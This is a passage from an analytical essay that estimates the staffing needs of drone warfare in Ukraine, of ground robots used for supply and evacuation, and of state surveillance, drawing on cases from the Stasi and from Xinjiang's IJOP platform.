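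The table compares the number of people in Ukraine's forward positions with the number behind them. The infantry figure is Lee's upper estimate applied to a front of 1,200 kilometres. The drone branch figure is calculated as 2.5 percent of the armed forces, the share Brovdi gave in June 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine. The estimate for everyone working with drones comes from Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*, and the official total for the armed forces comes from ABC News' *Ukraine grapples with a shortage of troops at the front* (2026), an Associated Press story. Some people are counted in more than one group.

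| Group | People | Per kilometre of front |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry in forward positions | 7,200 | 6 |
| Unmanned Systems Forces | 25,000 | 21 |
| Everyone in the drone programme | 80,000 | 67 |
| Whole armed forces | 1,000,000 | 830 |

The infantry figure is low partly because Ukraine rarely relieves these soldiers, who usually stay in position for at least three months and sometimes for six or nine. Lee mentions a study, cited by Ukraine's military ombudsman, which found that soldiers lose much of their effectiveness after about 40 days. If Ukraine gave them 80 days off after every 40 days in position, it would need 21,600 infantry to fill the same posts, which is still far fewer than the number of people who work with drones.

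Ukraine founded the Unmanned Systems Forces in June 2024. The branch had grown to 2 percent of the armed forces by November 2025, when Brovdi reported to President Zelensky, according to the President of Ukraine's *Development of the Unmanned Systems Forces and Domestic Drone Production*. ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) put the share at 3 percent in June 2026, slightly above Brovdi's figure that month. Brovdi wants the branch to reach 5 percent, or about 50,000 people, and credits it with a third of all Russian losses over the previous year.

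The branch's crews depend on infantry in front of them and on an army that supplies and defends the whole area, so three such branches, together less than a tenth of the armed forces, could not do all the fighting alone. Most of Ukraine's other drone crews serve in ordinary brigades.

Russia is also moving people into drone units. Brovdi said that Russia had assigned 100,000 people to drones and other uncrewed systems by 1 April 2026 and 114,000 by early May, and might reach 168,000 by the end of the year (Buderatskyi and Protz, 2026, *Russia plans to expand UAV units to a force of 168,000 troops*). General Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, gave almost the same figures (The Kyiv Independent, 2026, *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces to 165,500*). Their agreement is weak confirmation, since both presumably relied on Ukrainian intelligence. The Russian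 total is closer in scope to Ukraine's 80,000 than to the 25,000 in Brovdi's branch.

Drones also require workers outside the army. According to Molloy, more than 500 Ukrainian companies made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, up from seven companies making about 5,000 in 2022. If a full-time employee works 1,750 hours a year, the industry needs about 2,600 workers for each hour of labour that one drone requires. At an assumed five hours per drone, it would need about 13,000 workers, not counting those who make the parts, some of them in China.

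Crews also need teachers. *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026) describes a five-week first course for pilots, which follows 51 days of basic military training. More than 30 non-governmental organisations teach soldiers to use uncrewed systems. Three of the largest have trained over 250,000 people since 2022, many of whom presumably took more than one course. The state exempts some of these organisations' instructors from military service, so they do work the army depends on but aren't included in its headcount.

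### Did the armies shrink?

Ukraine's army grew too fast after the 2022 invasion to train all its recruits, according to Matlack and Gill. It still has about a million people on the books, but its fighting strength is lower. In March 2026 the defence minister said that about 200,000 soldiers had deserted or left their units without permission, and the Associated Press reported in October that some units were at half strength. Kofman told Albats (2026), in *Ukraine's Policy*, that the drone forces were growing largely by recruiting from the rest of the army. He compared this to cannibalism, because every soldier who transfers from the infantry leaves a gap there. A new drone brigade announced in 2026 accepted transfers from other units and sought analysts and accountants as well as pilots.

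Kofman estimates that Russia recruited about 30,000 people a month in 2024 and 2025, which at first covered its losses and allowed the army to grow slightly. In the last months of 2025, losses rose to 35,000 to 40,000 a month. In December 2026 Ukraine's new commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said Russia was still losing more soldiers than it could replace. If so, the Russian army is shrinking because drones are killing its soldiers, rather than because it needs fewer of them.

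Watling thinks Ukraine was short of infantry before it came to rely on drones, and that it used its advantage in drones to make up for the shortage. A commentator in RUSI's *Where do Ukraine and Russia stand on the battlefield* (2026) argued in February that "manpower is now no longer the critical factor". Ukrainian commanders disagree. Lee had not met a brigade that thought it had enough infantry, and an officer near Pokrovsk told the Associated Press in October that the battalion barely had enough people to hold its sector.

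But the commentator was right that the thin line has held against a larger army. Russian forces gained an average of 9.8 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2025 and 2.9 in the same months of 2026, or somewhat more counting areas they had only infiltrated, according to ISW's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026). Ukraine could not have held the line with six riflemen per kilometre and no drones, so in defence drones have replaced a large number of infantry.

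Attacking takes many more people than defending. Watling estimates a company on the offensive, typically 100 to 150 soldiers, needs about a battalion's worth of support from drones, artillery, jammers and engineers. Lee believes Ukraine could have advanced much deeper in the south in early 2026 if it had had soldiers to send through the gap it opened.

### How soldiers get through

Since 2025 Russia has relied on infiltration, in which groups of two to five soldiers try to slip between Ukrainian positions without fighting. Watling describes them hiding from thermal cameras under sheets held away from their bodies, while a command post follows them by drone and directs them by radio. They carry food for several days and hide once they are behind the line. When enough of them have gathered, they attack supply routes and drone crews.

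Most of these soldiers die on the way. A Ukrainian officer in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian officer* (2026) said that 60 to 70 percent do, and drone operators in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold* said that only one in fifteen survives. Kofman explains why the tactic can work anyway. A platoon of 30 makes 15 pairs, and if 30 percent get through, nine soldiers are behind the line. If only one in fifteen gets through, two are. Five platoons would therefore put between 10 and 45 soldiers behind the line, a serious problem where the defenders have six infantry per kilometre.

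In the autumn of 2025, Russian assault troops got into Kupiansk, a town in north-eastern Ukraine, and hid in basements in the industrial district. About 170 drone crews supported the Russian army in the area, according to FPRI. Kofman says that neither side controlled the town while the Russians were in the basements, and that the Ukrainians spent weeks driving them out. Ukraine's counterattack eventually succeeded.

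Drones were poorly suited to clearing buildings and trenches. A drone can watch a doorway, but it usually cannot tell whether a basement is empty. FPV drones carry small charges, and Watling notes that soldiers can easily protect a position against them. A heavier bomb might bring down the building, but somebody would still have to check what was underneath. In the drill Watling describes, it takes seven people to clear a trench that may hold two. One soldier covers the way ahead, another throws grenades and a third watches the sky for drones, while three more stay outside to protect them and a commander directs both teams. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026) reports that a ground robot held a position for weeks, but argues that clearing and holding towns still takes soldiers.

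Russian infiltration has created a new job for Ukrainian infantry. In Militarnyi's *Special Counter-Infiltration Teams Join Ukrainian Defense Forces’ Battle Formations* (2026), Drapatyi describes teams that search for Russians behind the forward positions and kill them. No Ukrainian regulation had previously provided for such units. Some of the infantry that drones replaced at the front are therefore needed a few kilometres behind it.

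### From a front line to a population

A government that wanted to control its own population with fewer people could not copy this system directly. Few civilians remain near the front, so drone crews can treat almost anyone walking towards their lines as an enemy. In a town, nearly everyone outside is going to work, school or the shops. Lee says that software on the Hornet, a Ukrainian attack drone, marks possible targets for the operator but also marks things that are not targets. At the front, such a mistake often wastes a drone costing less than $5,000, but in a town it could kill a bystander. The British found in Iraq that killing innocent people can push others to the rebels' side.

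The measure of success also differs. An army at the front succeeds by killing enemy soldiers. A government usually wants most of its population alive, working and paying taxes, so it has to find the few people it regards as opponents and question or detain them. A ruler who treated everyone outdoors as an enemy could hold an area with very few personnel, but nobody there could farm or trade.

Ukraine can also tolerate some infiltrators getting through, because they still have to cross more watched ground before they reach anything important. A government's opponents at home are already behind the line, and most of them live in ordinary houses, so police normally have to work in places like the basements of Kupiansk.

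In other ways, a government fighting opponents at home has an easier task than Ukraine. Its opponents rarely have jammers, artillery or many drones of their own, so its crews can work in the open and drive to their posts. The Ukrainian army used more than 200,000 FPV drones a month in 2025. A government at home would lose far fewer machines, so it would need fewer people to build them and to train replacement pilots. Against armed groups in thinly populated areas, where strangers are easy to spot from the air, drones might replace a larger share of troops than in Ukraine.

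Controlling a city would still take many people, and much of their work would be indoors or face to face, where drones are least useful. By the earlier calculation, a force of 20 per 1,000 inhabitants would have about 2,700 people on duty at any moment in a city of one million. That is more than a third of the infantry in forward positions along the entire Ukrainian front.

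## Ground robots in supply, evacuation and combat

Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 31,000 supply and evacuation missions in October 2026, over four times as many as in January. A few have also held positions or taken prisoners with no Ukrainian soldier nearby. They save lives by keeping people off the most dangerous stretch of ground, but they still need operators, mechanics and soldiers to unload them. Whether they reduce the number of people needed depends on what they replace. A robot does the work of many soldiers carrying supplies on foot, but it probably takes more labour than a pickup truck on a safe road.

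### From the depot to the trench

*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how a load reaches the front. Large trucks take it to a distribution point in the rear. Soldiers then move it to pickups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally carry it themselves. The load shrinks with each transfer, and the repeated stops create a pattern that Russian drones can spot. Robots take over at the last point a driver can reach at tolerable risk.

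| Leg | Without robots | In units with many robots |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to distribution point | Truck and driver | Truck and driver |
| Towards the kill zone | Pickup and driver | Pickup and driver, or a robot |
| Through the kill zone | All-terrain vehicle or motorcycle | Ground robot or heavy drone |
| Last stretch to the position | Soldiers on foot | Ground robot or heavy drone |
| Unloading | Soldiers at the position | Soldiers at the position |

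Robots also carry wounded soldiers back from the front. The 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own battalion of ground robots, reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. This probably saves a lot of labour, since carrying a stretcher over rough ground usually takes at least four people. But evacuation by robot can be very slow. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to fetch a casualty from 12 kilometres away. Another soldier was trapped for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed the first six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him out.

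Evacuating a wounded soldier by robot can also take more people than the operator. In LB.ua's *If there's a chance to replenish supplies at positions* (2026), an officer of the Third Army Corps describes a rescue across a hundred metres of open ground. The unit sacrificed one robot as a decoy while a second drove up to the position. Infantry shot down the drones attacking it, and someone had to lift the wounded soldier on board before the operator could drive the robot three kilometres to safety.

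### What the mission counts show

Ukrainian units log robot missions in Delta, the software that gives commanders a shared picture of the battlefield. *Robots at work* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026) lists 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January and 25,143 in August. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) gives 31,398 for October.

The early growth came from more units using robots. Between January and May the number of units with ground robots rose from 117 to 230, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year* (2026). The average stayed at just over 60 missions per unit per month, or about two a day. Some of the increase in missions may also come from better record-keeping, because units earn points to spend on equipment for each successful mission they log. The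 count doesn't seem to include failed missions, which also take labour.

According to Bidochko, about 95 percent of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2 percent are combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tonnes in January 2025. A year later, they were delivering 300 tonnes a month.

### How much labour a robot saves

The table below estimates the labour needed to move 300 tonnes over the last several kilometres. The robot's load is 250 kilograms, the midpoint of the 200 to 300 kilogram range given in *Machines instead of people* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The other loads, the crew sizes and the times are assumptions.

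| Carrier | Load | Trips | People per trip | Hours per trip | Hours of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier on foot | 20 kg | 15,000 | 1 | 8 | 120,000 |
| Pickup | 500 kg | 600 | 2 | 2 | 2,400 |
| Robot, operator only | 250 kg | 1,200 | 1 | 5 | 6,000 |
| Robot, operator and two helpers | 250 kg | 1,200 | 3 | 5 | 18,000 |

Even with two helpers, the robot needs less than a sixth of the labour of soldiers on foot, but several times as much as the pickup, which is faster and carries more. A brigade would have used pickups for most of the route before Russian drones made the roads so dangerous, so part of the labour the robots save is labour that the drones had added.

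A government controlling its own population could usually keep using pickup trucks. To save labour on safe roads, it would need self-driving vehicles, like the driverless trucks already in commercial service. It would still need people to load and unload them.

RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) similarly argues that robots in general "do not drastically reduce overall personnel requirements" because a person steers them from a distance, although the operator survives when the robot is destroyed. The commentary gives no staffing figures. The estimate above supports its claim when robots replace a vehicle, but not when they replace a line of soldiers with backpacks.

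### Operators and mechanics

Published accounts describe the people who support the robots but give no standard number per machine. The Lowy Institute (2025), an Australian research organisation, reports that each mission typically requires a team of soldiers to supervise and support it. In *UGVs Are Basically Glovo at War* (Koval, 2026), Viktor Pavlov, an officer in the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot battalion, says that every combat unit needs a workshop with network engineers, radio technicians, mechanics and welders. His battalion uses software to receive and schedule orders, much like a food delivery service, but still doesn't have enough people to keep up.

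The best staffing figures come from an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, which reports that Ukrainian brigades put repair workshops of 10 to 12 people in their battalions of uncrewed systems. A Lithuanian vehicle for repairs closer to the front carries two technicians, a 3D printer and welding equipment, and can work for two days without support. Ground robots need more repair than aerial drones because mud, rough ground and mines wear out their tracks and motors.

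These figures allow a rough estimate for the whole army. Ukraine ran about 1,000 missions a day in October. If each took one operator five hours, about 210 operators would be driving at any moment, and with a relief factor of five Ukraine would need just over 1,000. If each of the 230 units that had robots in May also had one workshop, the workshops would employ between 2,300 and 2,760 people. Some of them repair aerial drones, so not all of this work is on ground robots. The estimate for operators is probably low, because units often send robots out at night, when they are harder to see, and so need more operators at once.

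Mechanics may therefore outnumber operators. If so, software that let one person drive several robots would remove only a minority of the jobs, and tougher robots that needed fewer repairs might remove more.

The total is still small compared with the labour of doing the same work on foot. If every mission in October had carried 250 kilograms, moving the same weight without robots would have taken nearly 13,000 soldiers, each carrying 20 kilograms on one trip a day. Ukraine never had that many soldiers to spare, so without robots it would probably have delivered less and left more positions short of food and ammunition.

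### One robot in place of a garrison

In late 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade reported that a single robot with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days. Mykola Zinkevych, who led the operation, said no soldiers were there with it. The robot needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours, according to the Atlantic Council, or about 22 times over the 45 days. Aerial drones watched the surrounding ground, and an operator controlled the gun remotely.

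No soldiers were at the position, but the robot still needed an operator post. A post takes two to five people, depending on the length of their shifts, plus part of the time of the mechanics and drone crews. If three infantry soldiers had held the position instead, they would have needed no relief during the 45 days, because Ukraine often leaves its infantry in place for months. In that case, the robot would have saved few people or none. If the army had given the soldiers two days off for every day in position, it would have needed nine of them, and using the robot would have saved people.

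Robots compare better if one operator can look after several quiet positions, at least until more than one comes under attack. Oleh Fedoryshyn of the armed-robot maker DevDroid said in an article for CEPA, a Washington research institute, that it is easier to control an area for 24 hours from a safe place 50 kilometres away. Operators who can sleep and eat normally may also do the job for much longer than soldiers in a dugout.

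Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert quoted in RUSI's *'Robots don't bleed'*, thinks robots would struggle to hold ground for long and compares them to tanks without infantry support. The 45-day case shows that a robot can hold one position when drones are watching its surroundings, but not that a whole line of robots could do without infantry nearby.

### Taking positions and prisoners

In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade attacked Russian positions using only aerial drones and ground robots. Russian soldiers surrendered, and the brigade reported no casualties of its own. Zinkevych said the operation also regained territory (Tucha 2026, *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*). Because this operation and the 45-day defence succeeded, the brigade turned his robot platoon into a separate strike unit, NC13.

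Soldiers still have to search and guard the prisoners, although they can do it farther from the front. For a government making arrests at home, holding people in custody would be a much larger part of the job than getting them to surrender.

Near Kupiansk in February 2026, ground robots and drones cleared a Russian strongpoint without any Ukrainian soldier entering the battlefield, according to CEPA. The article does not mention who held the strongpoint afterwards, but it quotes a soldier from the 3rd Assault Brigade who thinks infantry must follow: "Where there is no Ukrainian infantry, the enemies will be." If robots make the assault but soldiers then occupy the position, the attack puts fewer people at risk, but holding the front still takes as many people as before, or more.

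A larger attack failed in the autumn of 2026, when Ukraine sent 28 armed robots and no soldiers towards Russian lines near Lyman and Russian drones defeated them, according to Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* attributes the number to Russian sources. Some of the robots carried grenade launchers and anti-tank weapons, and others carried explosives to detonate at the target. If each had its own operator, the attack took at least 28 people, about as many as an infantry platoon. However, the operators survived the failed attack and could try again.

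Robots did better as part of a larger force. The Third Army Corps reported that its autumn offensive, Operation Vivaldi, had regained 277 square kilometres by mid-October. NC13 used bomber drones to drop small ground robots loaded with explosives. Ukrainian commanders told Reuters that combining aerial drones and ground robots could help offset their troop shortage, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). But the territorial gains came from the whole operation, and it is hard to tell how many soldiers the robots saved.

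### What "6,000 lives saved" means

NC13 credits its robots with saving 6,000 lives. Zinkevych told Tucha that this is the number of people the unit replaced with robots on strike missions. Destroying a dugout and the soldiers inside might take up to eight people, but the unit sends two robots with explosives instead.

The total counts places on missions, so one soldier who would have gone on 20 missions adds 20 to it. It also includes soldiers who would have survived. If the total covers the same nine months as the unit's other results, and each soldier would have gone on one mission a week, about 150 soldiers would have filled the 6,000 places. That is still a useful saving, though the figure doesn't subtract NC13's own operators and mechanics.

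The figure looks high even as a count of places. In those nine months the unit reported more than 60 assaults and special operations, 103 sabotage missions and more than 400 strikes. At eight people each, that comes to about 4,500 places even if none of the categories overlap, though some of the assaults would presumably have needed larger groups.

The defence ministry made a similar claim in April 2026, saying that robots had saved lives more than 22,000 times by going into dangerous areas in place of soldiers. That is slightly below the number of missions logged in the first three months of the year, so the ministry seems to have counted most missions as a life saved, although many of the soldiers would have survived if they had gone instead.

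Keeping soldiers out of danger can still reduce the number of people an army must recruit, because it has fewer dead and badly wounded to replace. According to the Modern War Institute's article, the Ukrainian General Staff reports that robotic systems have cut casualties by up to 30 percent. If a brigade had been losing 100 soldiers a month, a 30 percent cut would mean it needed 30 fewer recruits a month, though it would still need the same number of people at any one time. A government whose opponents rarely kill its police or soldiers would gain much less from this.

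### The plan to replace a third of the infantry

The commander of the Third Army Corps, Andriy Biletskyi, set a goal of replacing a third of the corps' front-line infantry with robots by the end of 2026. An officer told LB.ua in May that this was feasible with enough state support, but that robots would never fully replace infantry.

Members of the corps have described the goal in different ways. An instructor told LB.ua that it meant replacing a third of infantry tasks, mainly supply. *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, said the corps wanted to replace about a third of its front-line troops. Replacing a task does not always replace a soldier. A robot that brings water to a trench takes over one of the soldiers' tasks, but the army still needs them in the trench. Biletskyi told Reuters that infantry now performs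 only 10 percent of the tasks it did before drones became a constant threat, but this has not allowed the Ukrainian army to do without 90 percent of its infantry.

The corps does not appear to have published how many soldiers it has withdrawn, so it is unclear whether it is close to its goal. A battalion commander estimated in November that robots handled about 80 percent of its front-line supply, according to EconoTimes. That is great progress with one task, but it gives little indication of how many infantry still hold positions. Biletskyi is also no longer in charge of the plan, since Dmytro Rohoziuk took command of the corps in October, according to RBC-Ukraine.

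### How many robots it would take

Yuliia Trybushna of the Ukrainian manufacturer NUMO Robotics told CEPA that replacing most soldiers in front-line positions would take 150,000 to 200,000 robots a year. Her company would benefit from such orders, but the estimate also reflects how many machines the war destroys. By August, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence had contracted more than 22,000 robots for 2026, according to the ministry's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026).

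Lee's upper estimate is that about 7,200 infantry hold Ukraine's forward positions. The manufacturer's figure implies at least 20 robots a year for each of these soldiers, although it may include robots for supply and for positions farther back. Assuming each robot takes 100 hours to build, the industry would need between 8,600 and 11,400 full-time workers. Replacing the infantry could therefore add more jobs in industry than it removed from the trenches. Ukraine might still welcome that exchange, since it can employ people in factories who could not fight.

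The number of robots needed depends on how many missions each one survives. A commander in Ukraine's Khartiia brigade reported that robots near Kupiansk now survive three or four missions, down from 12 to 15 (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*). Drones and mines destroy most of them. At October's rate of missions, Ukraine would use up about 108,000 robots a year if each lasted 3.5 missions, and about 28,000 if each lasted 13.5.

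Conditions near Kupiansk are probably worse than average. A robot company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal in 2025 that the unit had lost only two robots in its last 60 missions, one of them because of an operator's mistake.

Heavy robot losses can also force an army to send soldiers on supply runs again. Ukraine says that it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that Russia had to go back to using soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The claim is uncertain because the Ukrainian General Staff's separate count shows only 3,213 since 2022. If Ukraine is right about the supply runs, an army that relies on robots needs either a large stock of spares or enough soldiers to take over when the robots run out.

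## Surveillance and the work it creates

Software has made it much cheaper to collect and review information about a population, but somebody still has to visit, question or detain the people it picks out. In Xinjiang, in north-western China, the authorities advertised about 100,000 security jobs the same year they introduced a system for listing suspects automatically. In China more generally, police departments that bought face recognition software later hired fewer officers. The number of staff needed for surveillance seems to depend mostly on how many suspects a government chooses to follow up.

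### The Stasi's staff

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, did most of its surveillance work by hand. In its last years it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informants, according to the BStU, the agency that took over its files. The country had 16.4 million inhabitants, so there were about 5.5 employees and 11.5 informants for every 1,000 people.

Many of the employees, including the kitchen staff, did not watch anyone. The Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, a handbook on the ministry, lists departments for border control and prisons as well as those that opened mail, tapped telephones and shadowed suspects. The department responsible for churches, culture and the political opposition had only 461 people in Berlin in 1989, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive. More than 200 of them, nearly half the department, ran informants,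 who were not on the payroll.

All this information did not save the East German government, which still needed officers willing to make arrests. *Strength in Numbers* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024) recounts that on 8 October 1989 the country's leaders ordered the Stasi to arrest a large number of East Germans, and that the local offices ignored the order.

### What software has taken over

Surveillance has four steps, and software has changed them to very different degrees.

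| Step | The Stasi's method | What software does now | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Informants, opened mail, tapped phones, shadowing | Records from cameras, phones and databases | Searching phones, visiting homes, maintaining equipment |
| Reviewing | Officers read and listened | Transcribes speech, matches faces, searches text | Checking doubtful results |
| Selecting suspects | Officers judged each file | Lists people who fit a rule or pattern | Setting the rules, deciding hard cases |
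| Following up | Officers visited, questioned and arrested | Very little | Nearly all of it |

Automation saves a lot of labor in the reviewing step, but much of that is work governments never did. Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, had over 160,000 security cameras by 2016 and 1,000 people to monitor them around the clock. If each post takes five employees to staff around the clock, about 200 people were on duty at once, with about 800 cameras each. If one person can watch 20 screens, watching every camera would have taken 40,000 employees. Without software, nobody looked at most of the footage. Face recognition can compare every face with a list, so the city can watch far more footage while keeping most of the 1,000 employees.

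Software saves more labour when the police already know whom they want. Keeping a team of three on one person day and night would take about 15 employees. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes how the Moscow metro's face recognition system, Sfera, does a similar job at the ticket gates. By 2022 Sfera had led police to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many past protesters said police arrested them ahead of large holidays. The watchlist was short enough for the police to handle the alerts.

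An officer still has to respond to a surveillance alert. Police in New Orleans quietly received real-time alerts from face recognition cameras for two years, according to The Marshall Project (2025). The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) reports that several American states require further work before an arrest by forbidding police to rely on a face match alone. A dictator could drop that requirement but would still need someone to make the arrest.

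Transcription could cut the work of listening to telephone calls even more sharply. Suppose a government taps 10,000 lines, each with an hour of calls a day. Listening to everything would take about 2,100 employees. If software transcribed the calls and a language model passed 2 percent of them to a person, 42 employees would be enough. The language models that police are known to use do simpler work. Salon (2026) describes Draft One, a product that writes police reports from body-camera audio, and warns that details it makes up could end up in sworn testimony if officers don't check the reports carefully. In September 2026 the Center for Humane Technology (2026) clarified that police were not using the AI agents a guest had described on its podcast, but might in future.

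Governments also need fewer reviewers if they accept more mistakes. Sania and colleagues cite reports that Israeli analysts spent 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system marked as a target in Gaza, checking that the target was male. According to these reports, the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. The Israeli military says that its analysts verify targets against international law and its own rules. At 20 seconds each, one analyst could approve 1,440 names in an eight-hour shift, and about 144 of them would be wrong.

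### Recruitment in Xinjiang

Xinjiang has about 24 million inhabitants, nearly half of them Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. The government expanded its police there after riots in 2009 and a series of attacks in the following years, and the expansion accelerated when Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary in August 2016. *Securitizing Xinjiang* (Zenz and Leibold, 2019) traces this expansion through official job adverts. An earlier version of the study, included in Zenz's submission to the US Congress, *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs* (2018), counts 100,680 security jobs advertised in Chen's first twelve months, compared with 64,505 in the previous ten years.

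The study counted advertised jobs rather than hires, so it had to estimate the size of the force. It started from 21,480 police in 2007, assumed that Xinjiang had filled three-quarters of the roughly 140,000 police jobs it advertised from 2008 onwards, and subtracted 3 percent a year for people who left. This gives 112,886 police in 2017, or 4.8 per 1,000 inhabitants. The study puts the national figure at 2.1 per 1,000, though its own total of 2.6 million Chinese police works out at about 1.9. Even if Xinjiang had filled only half the jobs, it would have had about 3.5 police per 1,000, so the conclusion that it was unusually heavily policed seems safe.

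The real density was higher. The Uyghur Human Rights Project (2023) points out that the estimate leaves out the paramilitary People's Armed Police, the many other officials who help the police, and the forces of the Production and Construction Corps, a large state settlement and business organisation. A 2013 BBC report, cited by Zenz, put the armed police at 70,000. Including the armed police brings the density to nearly 8 per 1,000. East Germany had about 10, counting regular police and full-time Stasi staff, but a full comparison isn't possible because China doesn't disclose the size of its secret police.

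About 86 percent of the new jobs were for assistant police, most of them at "convenience police stations", which stood every 300 to 500 metres in the densest parts of the cities. By one estimate, the region had built or renovated 7,300 of these stations by March 2017. It was advertising for 12 or 13 assistants per station, enough to keep only two or three on duty at all times if each post takes five people to fill around the clock. Assistants patrolled, often in 24-hour shifts, and ran checkpoints. In Urumqi, which was divided into 6,281 small patrol areas, some 86,000 people, including volunteers, worked in the patrol system, or 86 people for every one who watched the cameras.

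The cameras, the recruitment and the campaign of mass detention expanded at about the same time, so the adverts cannot show that the cameras created all these jobs. Chen had also introduced the same kind of police station in Tibet in 2011. Some of the hiring was a way of buying support. The jobs paid well for people with little education, and many went to Uyghurs, who then policed their own communities. Several of the study's sources said that the authorities threatened to detain minority officers who wanted to resign. A government that can do this depends less on its enforcers' consent than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, at least while other enforcers are willing to carry out the threat.

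### One week of automated suspicion

Leaked police bulletins, published in 2019 by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), show more clearly how automated selection creates work. They concern the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and other sources to list people as suspicious. The Chinese government called the leaked documents a fabrication, but James Mulvenon, an expert in authenticating classified Chinese documents, judged them "very authentic".

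The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports that the platform listed 24,412 people in four southern prefectures between 19 and 25 June 2017.

| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training", meaning internment camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
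| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 3% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

If each case took two people half a day, one week's list would have kept about 5,800 employees busy. That is only about 5 percent of the region's estimated police, so visits to suspects cannot explain most of the recruitment. Patrols and checkpoints took many more people. Each detainee then had to be guarded for at least a year, according to the camps' operating manual.

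Many of the people on the list were hard to check. Some had moved away, some had phones that were not registered in their real names, and some had died and somebody else was using their documents. The bulletin told local officials to send police, village organisations and visiting work teams into homes to investigate, and to enter what they found about "unsatisfactory and unreliable people" into the platform. The police app also prompted officers to record details such as a person's blood type and household electricity meter reading. People therefore still had to do much of the data collection, and each visit could supply data for the next list.

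Arrests also led police to other people. *Preventative Policing as Community Detention in Northwest China* describes how police in Urumqi detained a Kazakh woman in May 2017 and scanned her phone. The scan led them to a Uyghur woman in Kazakhstan, whom the detainee then telephoned.

Four days after the list of 24,412, the command sent out a longer one. Its *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017) says that the platform had examined 1,869,310 Uyghur users of the file-sharing app Kuai Ya and marked 40,557 for investigation "one by one". Local officials had three days to report the results. If each case took two people four hours, that would have required about 9,000 people working twelve hours a day. But the bulletin also told officials to send anyone they could not yet clear to "concentrated training". Detaining people was quicker than investigating them fully, but it shifted the work to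 camp guards.

Automated selection increased the demand for staff to visit, question and detain people in Xinjiang, although it was not the only reason for the hiring. Sania and colleagues found that the platform used simple rules to decide on detentions, even though advanced cameras supplied some of its data. The technology did not determine how long the lists were, because stricter rules would have shortened them and the authorities chose to act on long ones.

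### False alarms as a staffing problem

Even a government that wants to detain only its real opponents will have a great many people to check if it screens everyone. The number depends on how often the software wrongly flags an innocent person:

**false alarms = innocent people screened × false alarm rate**

In a country of 10 million people, surveillance software with a false alarm rate of 1 percent wrongly flags about 100,000 people, whom the government then has to check. If one person in 10,000 is a real opponent and the software finds 99 percent of them, it also flags 990 real opponents, who make up less than 1 percent of everyone flagged.

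The staff needed for the checks depends on how often the government repeats the screening. The table again assumes two people and half a day per case, and 1,750 working hours per employee per year.

| Screening | False alarms per year | Employees needed to check them |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 100,000 | 460 |
| Every month | 1.2 million | 5,500 |
| Every week | 5.2 million | 24,000 |
| Every day | 36.5 million | 167,000 |

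At 20 per 1,000, the country's security force would number 200,000. Daily screening would keep most of its members busy checking innocent people. The figures in the lower rows are too high if the software keeps flagging the same people, since the police would not need to revisit them each time.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) applies this arithmetic more widely, to any system that predicts who is dangerous. Such a system needs a threshold for raising an alert. A low threshold gives the police too many false alarms and angers the people they visit, while a high one misses real opponents. Having people verify each alert limits the damage, but then alerts pile up and the software loses the speed that made it attractive. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot remove this trade-off, because opponents are rare and people change their behaviour once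 they know what the software looks for. Local officials also distort the data to please their superiors.

They are right that the trade-off remains, but better software can make it much less severe. If the false alarm rate fell from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the list of innocent people would shrink from 100,000 to 1,000, and five employees could check it once a year. A second program that examined each alert could have the same effect if its mistakes were independent of the first program's. They often won't be, because both programs would probably rely on the same phone records and the same distorted reports.

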